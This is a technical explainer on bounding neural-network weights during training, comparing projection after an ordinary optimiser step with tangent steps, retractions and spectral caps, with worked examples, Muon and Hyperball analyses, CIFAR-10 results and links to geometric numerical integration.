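# Constraining the optimisation step versus projecting the weights when training norm-bounded neural networks

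## What does it mean to bound a network's weights during training?

A neural network is a chain of simple operations, and most of its computation is multiplying vectors by matrices whose entries are the network's weights. Training adjusts these weights over many thousands of steps until the network makes few errors on its training data, usually without a firm limit on how large they can become. Norm-constrained training adds a limit by requiring every weight matrix to stay within a set of matrices that the designer chooses beforehand. The training algorithm can take an ordinary step and then move the weights back to the nearest allowed point, or it can choose steps that respect the limit from the start. These approaches overlap, because most algorithms of the second kind still end each step with a small correction. The comparison therefore depends largely on how much of a step the correction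 undoes, and on whether avoiding that loss is worth the extra computation.

The loss is a number that measures the network's error. The gradient G of a weight matrix W has the same shape as W, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as the corresponding weight rises. Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of the gradient, W ← W − ηG, where η is the learning rate. Gradients from small batches of data are noisy, so most optimisers (the algorithms that turn gradients into steps) use momentum, a running sum in which older gradients fade: M ← μM + G, with μ a little below one. Weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at every step, for some small λ, which shrinks them slightly towards zero. AdamW combines momentum and weight decay with a separate scaling for each weight. *Survey of Optimizers* (Xu, 2026) still treats it as the reference point for the field.

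### Singular values, norms and constraint sets

The matrix W with rows (1.2, −0.4) and (1.6, 0.3) sends the input (1, 0) to (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2, and the input (0, 1) to (−0.4, 0.3), which has length 0.5. It sends every other input of length 1 to an output whose length is between these two. The singular values of W are 2 and 0.5, the factors by which it stretches inputs along its principal directions. Any matrix has a decomposition W = UΣVᵀ, in which the columns of V are the principal input directions, the columns of U are the matching output directions, and the diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values. The columns of U and V are called the singular vectors.

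The spectral norm is the largest singular value, here 2, and is the greatest factor by which the matrix can lengthen any input. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries, here √4.25 or about 2.06, and equals the square root of the sum of squared singular values. The two norms are close in this example, but a matrix with 1,000 equal singular values has a Frobenius norm about 32 times its spectral norm. The Frobenius norm also takes much less computation to control. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reports that projecting an N×N matrix onto a fixed Frobenius norm takes on the order of N² operations, while an exact spectral projection generally takes on the order of N³.

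A norm ball contains all matrices whose norm is at most some radius R. The Frobenius sphere contains those whose Frobenius norm equals R exactly, and the spectral sphere those whose spectral norm equals R. An, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training*, train language models on both spheres. The Stiefel manifold is a good deal stricter. It is the set of matrices with orthonormal columns, WᵀW = I, and all the singular values of such a matrix equal one. (For a matrix with more columns than rows, the same condition applies to the rows.)

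The example matrix lies outside all of these sets if the radius is one. In each case the nearest allowed matrix keeps the singular vectors of W and changes only the singular values:

| Constraint set, radius 1 | Condition on the singular values | Singular values after moving W to the nearest allowed matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral-norm ball | none exceeds 1 | 1 and 0.5 |
| Spectral sphere | the largest equals 1 | 1 and 0.5 |
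| Frobenius sphere | their squares sum to 1 | 0.97 and 0.24 |
| Stiefel manifold | all equal 1 | 1 and 1 |

For the spectral sphere, An and colleagues use an approximation in their experiments that takes less compute. They divide the whole matrix by its spectral norm. In the example, this gives singular values of 1 and 0.25, so the smaller one shrinks too, although it was already within the limit.

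A ball allows singular values near zero, which make the layer almost discard the part of its input along the corresponding directions. The Stiefel manifold forces every singular value to one. Opinions differ on whether that is a gain. *Modular Manifolds*, an essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, counts it as a merit that a constraint can keep the ratio of largest to smallest singular value low, since such a matrix behaves more predictably. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) recall Miyato and colleagues' 2018 objection that pressing all singular values towards one limits the information the spectrum can carry.

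Fixing a matrix's Frobenius norm restricts the network much less than constraining the matrix to the Stiefel manifold. Modern language models contain normalisation layers, which rescale the vectors passing through them and then multiply by trainable gains. Wen and colleagues point out that if W is multiplied by c and the gains before it are divided by c, the network computes the same function. The overall scale of such a matrix is therefore redundant, and fixing it need not remove anything the network could represent. The Stiefel manifold also fixes the ratios between singular values, and a single scale factor cannot compensate for that.

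### Reasons for a bound

The most practical reason to bound the weights is to control the size of each step relative to them. Suppose an optimiser makes updates of Frobenius norm 0.02. Each update changes weights of norm 2 by one per cent, but if the weights grow to norm 20, the same update changes them by a tenth of a per cent. Xu notes that where the loss depends only on the direction of the weight matrix, the angle a step turns through is roughly this update-to-weight ratio, provided that the update is nearly perpendicular to the weights. Growing weights therefore slow learning even if the learning rate stays the same. With a fixed norm, a given learning rate produces about the same relative change throughout training.

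Weight growth can itself be a problem, because large weights tend to produce large activations (the vectors passed from layer to layer), and computers handle very large numbers badly. Xie, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* that the usual remedies, such as weight decay and careful initialisation, are too weak over long runs, and that engineers then add more normalisation layers and caps to keep training stable. Bounding spectral norms also helps limit how much a network's output can change when its input changes, which is relevant to robustness.

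Weight decay already has a similar effect to an explicit constraint, so none of this shows that the explicit constraint is necessary. In the noise-dominated model that Wen and colleagues analyse, weight decay balances the growth that updates cause, and the norm settles at a level that depends on the training settings. An explicit constraint gives the norm its intended value immediately, without the need to tune λ.

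### Tangent steps and retractions

Spheres and the Stiefel manifold are curved, so a straight step generally leaves them. The tangent space at a point W is the flat approximation to the surface there, made up of the directions along which the constraint holds to first order. On the Frobenius sphere, these are the directions A perpendicular to W, those for which the entrywise products of A and W sum to zero. Any update is the sum of a tangent component and a radial component parallel to W, which changes only the size of the weights. Subtracting the radial component gives a tangent step.

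For the Stiefel manifold the condition follows from expanding the constraint at W + A:

(W + A)ᵀ(W + A) = I + (AᵀW + WᵀA) + AᵀA.

The term AᵀW + WᵀA is first order in the size of the step, so A is tangent exactly when this term is zero. The remaining error, AᵀA, is second order, so a tangent step of size 0.01 leaves a small but nonzero error of about 0.0001.

A retraction removes this error. *Recursive Gradient Retraction Methods for Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization on Stiefel Manifolds* (2026) defines a retraction as a map that puts a tangent displacement onto the surface and preserves its first-order behaviour, so the result can differ from W + A only at second order. The polar retraction, (W + A)(I + AᵀA)^(−1/2), divides out the leftover term above. Another common retraction uses the QR decomposition to factor W + A into a matrix with orthonormal columns and an upper-triangular matrix,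 and keeps the first. For example, let W be the 2×2 identity and let A have rows (0, −0.1) and (0.1, 0). Both singular values of W + A are √1.01, about 1.005, and the polar retraction divides W + A by that number, which leaves a pure rotation through about 5.7 degrees.

Projection, by contrast, can follow any step. It replaces weights that have left the allowed set, however far, with the nearest allowed weights or an approximation that takes less compute. On the Frobenius sphere, projection and retraction are the same operation, division by the norm, but they differ in how much of the step they have to undo. On a sphere of radius one, projection completely undoes a step of length 0.1 that points straight outwards. A tangent step of the same length leaves the weights only 0.005 outside the sphere, and retraction removes that excess. Thinking Machines give this as their reason for using tangent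 steps, since the learning rate then nearly equals the distance the weights move.

### The matrix sign and Muon

The matrix sign, written msign, sets every non-zero singular value of a matrix to one and keeps its singular vectors, so if M = UΣVᵀ, then msign(M) = UVᵀ. For the example matrix, this is the rotation with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), the same matrix that the nearest-point rule gave for the Stiefel manifold. Msign can therefore be used to project weights, or to turn gradients or momentum into an update of standard size.

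Muon is the optimiser built on the latter use. Magakyan, Parrilo and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon*, name Kimi-K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the recent language models whose developers trained them with it. Its basic update is

M ← μM + G, then W ← W − η·msign(M).

The rule solves an optimisation problem, which *Error Feedback for Muon and Friends* (2025) states for a single gradient G. The problem is to find the change Δ to the weights, with spectral norm at most t, that gives the largest decrease in loss predicted from G. The predicted change in loss is the sum of the entrywise products of G and Δ, which equals Σ σᵢ(uᵢᵀΔvᵢ), where σᵢ are the singular values of G and uᵢ and vᵢ are its singular vectors. Since Δ stretches no vector by more than a factor of t, each uᵢᵀΔvᵢ is at least −t. Choosing Δ = −t·UVᵀ makes all of them equal to −t, so it solves the problem.

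This is also why the size of a Muon step is known in advance. All non-zero singular values of η·msign(M) equal η, whether the gradients that went into M were large or small. The update therefore has spectral norm η and Frobenius norm η√r, where r is the number of non-zero singular values. Implementations usually also multiply the update by a factor that depends on the shape of the matrix, but this factor is fixed before training.

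Computing the singular value decomposition at every step would be too slow, so Muon approximates the matrix sign by Newton–Schulz iteration. It first divides the matrix by its Frobenius norm, so that all singular values lie between zero and one, and then repeatedly applies an odd polynomial, a combination of X, XXᵀX and (XXᵀ)²X. Because XXᵀX = UΣ³Vᵀ, the polynomial acts on each singular value separately and leaves the singular vectors unchanged. With p(x) = 2x − 1.5x³ + 0.5x⁵, one of the polynomials that Magakyan and colleagues discuss, the smaller singular value of the example matrix goes from 0.243 to 0.464, 0.789, 0.994 and then 1.000. Very small values stay far from 1 because each pass only doubles values near zero. Five passes multiply them by about 32, so a singular value of 0.003 ends below 0.1.

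The usual settings trade accuracy for speed. PyTorch's *Muon* defaults to five passes with coefficients 3.4445, −4.775 and 2.0315. These raise small singular values faster, but a single pass sends 1 to 0.70 and 0.55 to 1.20, so the singular values end up only near one and the step size is known only approximately. In theory this does little harm, since *Convergence of Muon with Newton-Schulz* proves that Muon converges at the same rate as with the exact matrix sign, up to a constant factor that approaches one very quickly as the number of passes grows. The computing time is more noticeable, at between 2% and 17% of total training time depending on the set-up, according to *Gram Newton-Schulz*.

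### Where a constraint can act

Muon limits the size of each update but doesn't bound the weights themselves. Without weight decay, the spectral norm of W can grow by as much as nη over n steps, which is why Xie and colleagues call the method "half-aligned". A bound on the weights can enter the training step in four places.

The simplest way to bound a network's weights is to constrain them directly after each optimisation step. Hyperball, the method of Wen and colleagues, takes the update u from any existing optimiser, rescales it to length ηR, subtracts it from the weights, and then rescales the weights to Frobenius norm R. It does not remove the update's radial component beforehand. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization (2026)* expresses a group of optimisers in this form that differ mainly in their choice of norm. MuonH, which is Hyperball with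 Muon's update, uses the Frobenius norm, and MuonSphere uses the spectral norm.

A constraint can instead act on the direction of the step. In the general recipe that Thinking Machines describe, the optimiser finds the unit-length tangent direction that goes furthest along the gradient, multiplies it by the learning rate, subtracts it from the weights, and then retracts the weights to the manifold. Most such methods need the retraction. On a unit sphere, each tangent step of length η adds η² to the squared length of the weights, by Pythagoras' theorem. With η = 0.01, 10,000 steps without retraction would increase the length from 1 to 1.41. Xie and colleagues include a retraction in their spectral-sphere optimiser to stop this kind of accumulation. Li, Sajadmanesh and colleagues (2025) do the same in *StelLA*, where they train small add-on matrices on the Stiefel manifold for existing models.

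For some methods the correction is larger than second order. MACRO, the optimiser of An and colleagues, projects the momentum onto the tangent space and then applies the matrix sign, which can take the step out of the tangent space. With W = diag(1, 2), the direction diag(2, −1) is tangent to the Frobenius sphere, but its matrix sign, diag(1, −1), is not. The final return to the sphere must then correct a first-order change in the norm, as it would after an ordinary step.

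The update itself can also be designed to preserve the constraint. If S is skew-symmetric, meaning Sᵀ = −S, then the Cayley transform Q = (I − S)⁻¹(I + S) is an orthogonal matrix. Replacing W by QW rotates the columns of W without changing its singular values, so in exact arithmetic the weights need no correction afterwards. The literature nevertheless classes the Cayley transform as a retraction, and *Efficient Optimization with Orthogonality Constraint (2025)* lists it with the polar and QR formulas. *Orthogonal Weight Normalization (2017)* more helpfully distinguishes it as a technique that moves in the descent direction and stays on the manifold in one operation. Practical versions are less exact. *Stiefel-AdamW (2026)* replaces the matrix inverse with a fixed-point iteration that converges to the true transform, but runs it for only a few rounds, so the result is approximate.

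The loosest way to bound the weights is to pull them steadily towards the allowed set, without returning them to a surface at each step. Weight decay is the familiar example. Combined with updates of known size, it can even impose a hard limit. *Muon as a Residual Connection (2026)* reports a 2025 result by Sfyraki and Wang that Muon with weight decay is a Frank–Wolfe method on a spectral-norm ball. At each step, Frank–Wolfe methods move the weights part of the way towards an extreme point of the allowed set, and because the set is convex, the weights never leave it.

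## What happens when weights are projected back after an ordinary step?

Projecting the weights back to the allowed set after an ordinary optimiser step undoes part of that step. On a sphere, trigonometry gives the exact proportion that remains. For limits on singular values, the proportion depends on which of several corrections the designer chooses. These corrections change the matrix in different ways, and the compute they need differs by a factor of thousands.

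### Projection on a sphere

Let the weights W have Frobenius norm R, and let the update have length ηR, so η is the step's length relative to the weights. Hyperball rescales every update in this way. Let c be the cosine of the angle between the weights and the update. The optimiser subtracts the update, so the step points partly outwards and lengthens the weights when c is negative, and points partly inwards when c is positive.

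After the step, the weights have a component R(1 − ηc) along their old direction and a component ηR√(1 − c²) perpendicular to it. These are the two short sides of a right triangle, and the new weights are its hypotenuse. Projection changes their length but not their direction, so the angle θ between the old and the new weights satisfies

tan θ = η√(1 − c²) / (1 − ηc).

*Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) derives a more general version of the formula that includes weight decay. Decay shortens the triangle's side along the old weights, so the same update turns them slightly further. *Muown Implicitly Performs Angular Step-size Decay* (Hübler, Orvieto and colleagues, 2026) uses the same triangle to prove the formula for single rows of a weight matrix.

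With η = 0.1 and an update perpendicular to the weights (c = 0), the weights turn through 0.0997 radians, almost exactly η. With c = −0.8, the step lengthens the weights by about 8%, and after projection they have turned through only 0.0555 radians. With c = +0.8, the step shortens them by about 8% and the angle is 0.065 radians. The inward step turns them further because the same sideways displacement makes a larger angle when it is closer to the origin. When c is small, the angle changes little. At c = −0.1 it is 0.0982 radians, about 1.5% less than for a perpendicular update.

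The harm from projection therefore depends on how far c is from zero. If the loss doesn't depend on the scale of W, it is constant along the line from the origin through W, so the gradient has no component in that direction and c is zero. Plain gradient descent on such a loss already takes tangent steps, so an explicit tangent projection would change nothing.

However, most optimisers transform the gradient, and the result need not be tangent. Momentum includes old gradients, which were perpendicular to earlier weights but not to the current ones. Adam (AdamW without the weight decay) rescales each entry separately. For example, the weight vector (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient (0.8, −0.6) are perpendicular, but Adam's first update is roughly proportional to (1, −1), which has a cosine of −0.14 with the weights. In Xiao and colleagues' Muon runs, c changed sharply at the start of training and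 then settled at slowly varying negative values, but they found its direct effect on the angle was small.

The value of c also depends on which block of weights the projection rescales. Let W be the 2×2 identity matrix and let the update be a multiple of diag(1, −1). The update is perpendicular to W as a whole matrix, so projection onto the Frobenius sphere preserves the change in direction. But the update only lengthens one row and shortens the other, so a projection that fixes the length of each row, as in Hübler and colleagues' method, cancels it completely.

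### When the learning rate equals the distance moved

In the September 2025 Thinking Machines essay, Jeremy Bernstein works out the best tangent step for a weight vector w of length one and a gradient g. Among tangent updates of length η, the one with the largest predicted decrease in loss is

a = −η (g − w(wᵀg)) / ‖g − w(wᵀg)‖.

In exact arithmetic, w + a always has length √(1 + η²), so the code can return the weights to the sphere by dividing by that number, without computing the norm.

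Bernstein's argument for this design is that the learning rate should equal the distance moved. Under his rule, the weights turn through arctan η whatever the gradient, which is only about η³/3 less than η. If an optimiser instead takes an ordinary step and projects the weights back onto the sphere, the learning rate only limits how far they move. With η = 0.1, they can turn through any angle from zero to just over 0.1, depending on c, which can differ between layers and change during training.

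The argument is correct, but it combines two operations. Bernstein's rule removes the radial component and also restores the length of what remains. The sphere formula separates their effects. For η = 0.1, the angles in radians are:

| Cosine c | Ordinary step, then projection | Radial component removed, length not restored | Radial component removed, length restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0997 | 0.0997 | 0.0997 |
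| −0.1 | 0.0982 | 0.0992 | 0.0997 |
| −0.8 | 0.0555 | 0.0599 | 0.0997 |
| +0.8 | 0.0651 | 0.0599 | 0.0997 |

Removing the radial component makes little difference by itself, and for inward steps it slightly reduces the angle. Nearly all the gain comes from restoring the length, which is a choice about step size and may not always be a good one. If an update is almost parallel to the weights, its tangent part is small and may be mostly noise, yet the rule enlarges it to the full length η. When updates are nearly perpendicular to the weights, all three methods give practically the same result. *From Learning Rates to Rotational Schedules* (Graldi, Orvieto and Koloskova, 2026) states the same condition for Hyperball, where the learning rate directly sets the rotation as long as the updates are tangent.

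Bernstein notes that an earlier paper on image generators gives a similar motivation. In *Analyzing and Improving the Training Dynamics of Diffusion Models*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2023) found that weight growth was reducing the relative size of the updates in their networks. They therefore normalise each weight vector before every training step and again whenever the network uses it. The second normalisation makes the gradient tangent to the sphere. Otherwise, Adam's running estimate of the size of each gradient entry would include a radial component that the next projection erases.

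Karras and colleagues measured image quality by Fréchet inception distance, a statistical distance between generated and real images, where lower is better. It fell from 3.75 to 3.02 when they added this control, but they introduced a decaying learning rate at the same time, so the constraint may not account for all of the improvement.

*Training nGPT* (2026) describes a more direct version for a language model whose weight vectors lie on unit spheres. An optional operation subtracts the radial component of each gradient before the optimiser updates its running averages. As with Karras and colleagues' method, the rescaling that follows can tilt the final update away from the tangent plane, so the last normalisation may still make a first-order correction.

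### Seven maps on singular values

A sphere constraint fixes one number per matrix or row, whereas a limit on the spectral norm applies to every singular value and can be enforced in many ways. Newhouse and colleagues compare seven methods that change the singular values but not the singular vectors. They measure size with a spectral norm rescaled for the matrix's shape, which equals the ordinary spectral norm when the matrix is square.

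As an example, take a square matrix with singular values 1.00, 0.95 and 0.40 and a limit σmax = 1. A Muon step with η = 0.1 can raise each of them by at most 0.1, and does so if it points exactly along the existing singular directions. The matrix then has singular values 1.10, 1.05 and 0.50, and two of them exceed the limit. The seven maps have the following effects, where σ₁ is the largest singular value:

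| Map | Effect on the singular values | 1.10, 1.05 and 0.50 become |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | multiplies all by 1 − ηλ (here 0.9) | 0.99, 0.945, 0.45 |
| Spectral weight decay | multiplies the largest by 1 − λ (here 0.9) | 0.99, 1.05, 0.50 |
| Spectral normalisation | multiplies all by σmax/σ₁ | 1.00, 0.955, 0.455 |
| Stiefel projection | moves all to σmax | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Spectral hammer | sets the largest to σmax | 1.00, 1.05, 0.50 |
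| Spectral soft cap | applies x − αx³ and then x + αx³ (here α = 0.159) | 1.00, 0.97, 0.498 |
| Spectral hard cap | replaces each σ by min(σ, σmax) | 1.00, 1.00, 0.50 |

Only the hard cap is designed to return the nearest matrix in the spectral-norm ball. *MuCon* (2026) applies the same clipping to updates instead of weights, and argues that clipping is preferable to the matrix sign because, if only a few singular values are too large, the others don't need to change.

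Spectral normalisation is simple, but here it undoes much of the step. The step raised the smallest singular value from 0.40 to 0.50, and dividing the whole matrix by 1.10 reverses almost half of that increase. The middle value rose from 0.95 to 1.05, and the division brings it back to 0.955. The hard cap keeps the whole increase in the smallest value and half of the increase in the middle one. This is a worst case, since a real update rarely aligns this closely with the weights.

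The Stiefel row shows a large change because the example's weights start far from the Stiefel manifold. Weights kept on the manifold from the start of training would need only a small correction after each step.

Two of the maps change only the largest singular value, so in the example both leave the second at 1.05, above the limit. Newhouse and colleagues designed one of these maps, the spectral hammer, for AdamW, whose updates tend to be concentrated in a few singular directions, so correcting one direction per step may be enough. Muon's updates are about equally large in all singular directions, so several singular values can cross the limit together.

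Li (2026), in *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon*, nevertheless proposes a cap for Muon that acts on the top singular direction, and argues that it would not freeze training. Even without the part of the update that raises the largest singular value to first order, other singular values can grow, the top direction can rotate, and another direction can replace it. The change in the spectral norm also still has a second-order term that is never negative, much as a tangent step on a sphere ends slightly outside it. This preliminary analysis assumes that the loss does not depend on the scale of the weights, which is only approximately true of real networks.

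Under Muon, weight decay imposes a hard limit on a weight matrix's spectral norm w. Each step adds at most η to w, and decay removes ηλw. These balance at w = 1/λ, so a matrix whose norm starts below this value stays below it. With λ = 0.1, the limit is 10. The disadvantage is that decay shrinks every singular value by the same proportion, including those far below the limit.

### The soft cap and its guarantee

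The soft cap looks like an odd construction, since it subtracts a cubic term and then adds one back. Multiplying out the two polynomials shows the purpose:

x − 3α²x⁵ + 3α³x⁷ − α⁴x⁹.

The cubic terms cancel, so the reduction grows roughly with the fifth power of x. Large singular values therefore shrink much more than small ones. In the example, 1.10 shrinks by 0.10, while 0.50 shrinks by only about 0.002.

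Newhouse and colleagues prove that the soft cap can enforce an exact limit, σmax, on the spectral norm of the weights. If the norm is at most σmax before a Muon step, then for any learning rate η and weight decay λ there is a smallest α ≥ 0 for which applying the soft cap after the step keeps the norm at or below σmax.

The proof tracks the worst case. Weight decay first reduces the largest possible singular value to σmax(1 − ηλ), and the update then adds at most η, which gives

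k = σmax(1 − ηλ) + η.

The cap has to bring k back to σmax. When the steps are small, the polynomial is increasing over the relevant range, so any singular value smaller than k ends below the limit. Substituting k for x and setting the result equal to σmax gives an equation of degree four in α, which the code can solve numerically. With σmax = 1, η = 0.1 and no weight decay, k is 1.1 and α is about 0.159. If the learning rate falls to 0.001, α falls to about 0.018, so the correction weakens as the steps get smaller. When σmax = 1/λ, weight decay alone enforces the limit and α is zero.

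The proof assumes only one thing about the optimiser, that the spectral norm of its update is at most η. Muon satisfies this bound by design, but AdamW does not, so k has no known value for AdamW and no choice of α is certain to be strong enough. Newhouse and colleagues therefore offer no guarantee for AdamW, and they did not test either cap with it.

Even with Muon, the guarantee depends on how the matrix sign is approximated, because the usual coefficients can make the actual step larger than η. For their language-model runs, Newhouse and colleagues chose coefficients that never raise a singular value above 1.145. They computed α for a step another 5% larger, to allow for rounding errors.

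The calculation leaves a safety margin by assuming that every update lines up perfectly with the weights, which becomes less likely late in training. The cap then removes more than the step added, and the weights can shrink slightly. The hard cap has a different weakness, because its approximation error stays the same size throughout training. Once the learning rate is very small, these errors can add up faster than the steps.

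### The comparison on CIFAR-10

Newhouse and colleagues tested all seven maps with Muon on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. The networks had three layers of weights and a width of 256, and they trained for 50 epochs (passes through the data) with a learning rate that fell linearly to zero. The researchers tried 16 learning rates for each constraint setting. They also ran AdamW with every map except the two caps, for a total of about 1,600 training runs. For each map, they picked the run with the highest validation accuracy. The baseline was Muon with ordinary weight decay, one of the seven maps.

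Spectral normalisation, the soft cap and the hard cap came within 1% of the baseline's accuracy, with a lower Lipschitz bound. Spectral weight decay, Stiefel projection and the spectral hammer came within 4%. The ranking fits the example above fairly well, since the three best maps control the largest singular values without raising the small ones.

Spectral normalisation and Stiefel projection held the hidden layer's norm exactly at its target, while weight decay and both caps kept it below. The hammer let the norm rise above the target, although it had begun to fall again by the end of training. Spectral weight decay doesn't set a limit beforehand, so it was left out of this part of the comparison. Stiefel projection enforced its constraint exactly but still lost accuracy, which suggests that the choice of constraint set mattered more here than the precision of the projection.

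The best runs used fairly loose limits of 6 for spectral normalisation and the soft cap, 5 for the hard cap and Stiefel projection, and 4 for the hammer. The baseline's weight decay implied a limit of 10. The best learning rates ranged from 0.157 for spectral weight decay to 1.585 for ordinary weight decay, so a comparison at one shared learning rate could have given a different ranking.

With AdamW, however, only the hammer gave a competitive balance between loss and Lipschitz bound, as its designers had expected from the structure of AdamW's updates. A projection therefore can't really be judged separately from the optimiser it is used with.

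These results come from a very small network and a single random seed, so they are weak evidence for the order of the three leading maps, but they do support the broader division between those three and the rest. Newhouse and colleagues went on to use the same three in their experiments with transformers, the architecture of modern language models.

### The cost of each correction

Corrections that treat all singular values separately need products of whole matrices. For an m×n matrix with n no larger than m, their cost grows as mn², against mn for the others. The formulas give these approximate counts for a 4,096×1,024 matrix, with each multiplication and each addition counted as one operation:

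| Correction | Main computation | Operations (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | one multiplication per weight | 0.004 |
| Frobenius-sphere projection | measuring the norm, then rescaling | 0.013 |
| Spectral normalisation, spectral weight decay, hammer | two rounds of power iteration | 0.04 |
| Soft cap | two cubic polynomials | 34 |
| Stiefel projection | matrix sign, five passes | 97 |
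| Hard cap | two matrix signs, five passes each | 146 |

Power iteration finds the largest singular value, σ₁, by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and its transpose. The vector turns towards the top singular direction, and the factor by which the matrix stretches it approaches σ₁ from below. Stopping early therefore gives an estimate that is too small, and dividing by it leaves the matrix too large. Newhouse and colleagues used two rounds in their language-model runs, and the norms ended up around 10% above the limit. More rounds reduce the error, but slowly if several singular values are close to the largest, which is likely when the constraint keeps many of them near the same limit.

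An exact hard cap would require the full singular value decomposition. The number of operations also grows as mn², but the decomposition makes poor use of the matrix-multiplication units in graphics processors and usually needs higher numerical precision. Newhouse and colleagues avoid it by building the cap from the identity min(σ, β) = ½(β + σ − |β − σ|), where β is the limit. They use the matrix sign to compute the absolute value, which requires a second matrix-sign computation on a smaller square matrix.

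Muon already computes one matrix sign per step for its update, so Stiefel projection roughly doubles the optimiser's work. The soft cap increases it by about a third.

Better algorithms can shrink the difference. *Gram Newton-Schulz* does most of the iteration on the small square matrix XᵀX (or XXᵀ, whichever is smaller). For five passes on a matrix of this shape, this reduces the operation count from 97 billion to about 31 billion, and the measured time of the step falls by 40 to 50%. The method was built for Muon's updates, but it should also work for projecting weights because the algebra holds for any sequence of odd polynomials. In half precision, it needs an extra restart partway through to keep rounding errors from growing until training fails.

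## What does geometric numerical integration say about projection?

Numerical analysts faced the choice between projecting and constraining the step long before deep learning. They use finite steps to simulate systems such as planets and molecules, whose exact motion keeps certain quantities constant. Geometric numerical integration studies methods that keep those quantities constant in the simulation too. Gradient descent also moves in finite steps, and several of the field's results apply to it. However, the main result against projection concerns long simulations of systems that lose no energy, and a network in training is not such a system.

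### Gradient descent as a numerical method

If the steps of gradient descent became infinitely small, the weights would follow a smooth path, the gradient flow:

dW/dt = −∇L(W),

where L is the loss and ∇L(W) is its gradient. The simplest way to solve such an equation on a computer is the explicit Euler method. It assumes that the rate of change stays the same for a short time h, which gives W ← W − h∇L(W). This is gradient descent with learning rate h.

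Over a fixed stretch of time, the error of the Euler method shrinks in proportion to the step size h. *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems* (2025) stresses that this guarantee is far from sufficient when the steps cannot be made very small. For example, if a single weight w has loss 5w², its gradient is 10w and the flow shrinks w towards zero from any starting point. A gradient step with learning rate h multiplies w by 1 − 10h. A learning rate of 0.01 gives a factor of 0.9, close to the flow's 0.905, but a learning rate of 0.25 gives −1.5, and the magnitude of w grows without limit.

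The flow can also conserve quantities that gradient descent does not. If the loss doesn't depend on the scale of W, the gradient is always tangent to the sphere of constant Frobenius norm, so the flow leaves the norm unchanged. Gradient descent increases the norm only because its steps are finite, and projecting W back to the sphere restores the constant norm of the flow.

Other networks have weaker conservation laws. *Topology and Geometry of the Learning Space of ReLU Networks* (2026) describes one for networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero. For each hidden neuron, the sum of weight times gradient is the same over the incoming connections as over the outgoing ones. Gradient flow therefore keeps the squared length of the incoming weights minus that of the outgoing weights constant. For one incoming weight a and one outgoing weight b, a gradient step of size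 h multiplies a² − b² by 1 − (hu)², where u is the derivative of the loss with respect to the product ab. If hu is 0.1, the difference shrinks by 1% per step.

Fixing the norms of a and b separately is a stronger constraint, because the flow lets both norms grow as long as they grow together. It changes the flow itself rather than correcting an error of gradient descent. The new flow is dW/dt = −P∇L(W), where P removes the part of the gradient that would take the weights out of the constraint set.

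A geometric integrator is a numerical method that preserves a structural property of the exact solution. The property may be an invariant, such as energy or length, or group structure, such as the exact solution always being a rotation of the starting point. It may also be the symplectic structure of a mechanical system without friction. For a single position and momentum, this means that a patch of starting points changes shape as the system evolves but keeps its area.

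Hairer (2001), in *Geometric Integration of Ordinary Differential Equations on Manifolds*, illustrates geometric integration with a pendulum. The explicit Euler method with a step of 0.2 makes the pendulum's energy rise. The trapezoidal rule, which averages the rates of change at the start and end of the step, gives the correct periodic swing even with a step of 0.8. Short-term accuracy doesn't explain the difference. In a second example, a chain of three particles whose motion keeps the eigenvalues of a matrix constant, a fourth-order method fails to preserve those eigenvalues over a long run, while the error of the second-order trapezoidal rule stays bounded.

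### A rotation in steps of 0.1

A rotation in the plane is the smallest example that separates the methods. Let dx/dt = Ax, where A has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). Because A is skew-symmetric, Ax is always perpendicular to x, so the exact solution keeps its length and turns through 0.1 radians in a time of 0.1. A vector that starts with length one ends up as follows:

| Method, h = 0.1 | New value of x | Length after 100 steps | Turn per step (radians) |
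|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit Euler | x + hAx | 1.64 | 0.09967 |
| Euler, then projection | (x + hAx)/√1.01 | 1 | 0.09967 |
| Implicit midpoint rule | the solution y of y = x + hA(x + y)/2 | 1 | 0.09992 |
| Exact solution | – | 1 | 0.1 |

Euler's method multiplies the length by √1.01 at each step. The midpoint rule avoids this by evaluating the rate of change halfway between the old and new values, but this requires solving an equation for the new value. For this problem, the midpoint rule is the same as a Cayley transform, one of the exact rotation updates derived in the next section.

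Projection is fairly accurate here. After 100 steps, the projected method lags the exact solution by 0.033 radians out of 10, and the midpoint rule lags by 0.008. The two methods are closely related, since a projected Euler step of 0.1 gives the same rotation as a midpoint step of 0.09975.

Projection works this well because the largest part of Euler's error points straight outwards, where projection removes it. With more than one speed of rotation, the largest part of the error no longer points straight outwards. Take a vector in four dimensions that rotates in two separate planes, at speeds 1 and 3, with equal lengths in both. The exact motion keeps both lengths constant. At each step of 0.1, Euler multiplies the length of the slow part by √1.01 and that of the fast part by √1.09, and projection then rescales the whole vector. After 100 steps, the total length is exactly right, but the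 slow part is only about 2% as long as the fast part. The midpoint rule keeps both lengths exactly constant.

Projecting onto the Frobenius sphere can cause the same kind of error, because norm can still shift from one row or singular direction to another. This matters only if some part of the network depends on the balance between them.

### Projection keeps the order of accuracy

A method has order p if the error of a single step is of size h^(p+1), which makes the error over a fixed time about h^p. Projecting the result onto the constraint set after each step preserves this order. Hairer (2000) gives the standard argument in *Symmetric Projection Methods for Differential Equations on Manifolds*. The exact solution lies on the constraint set, so the distance from the computed point to the set is no larger than the error of the step. Moving to the nearest point in the set adds at most that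 distance, so the error at most doubles.

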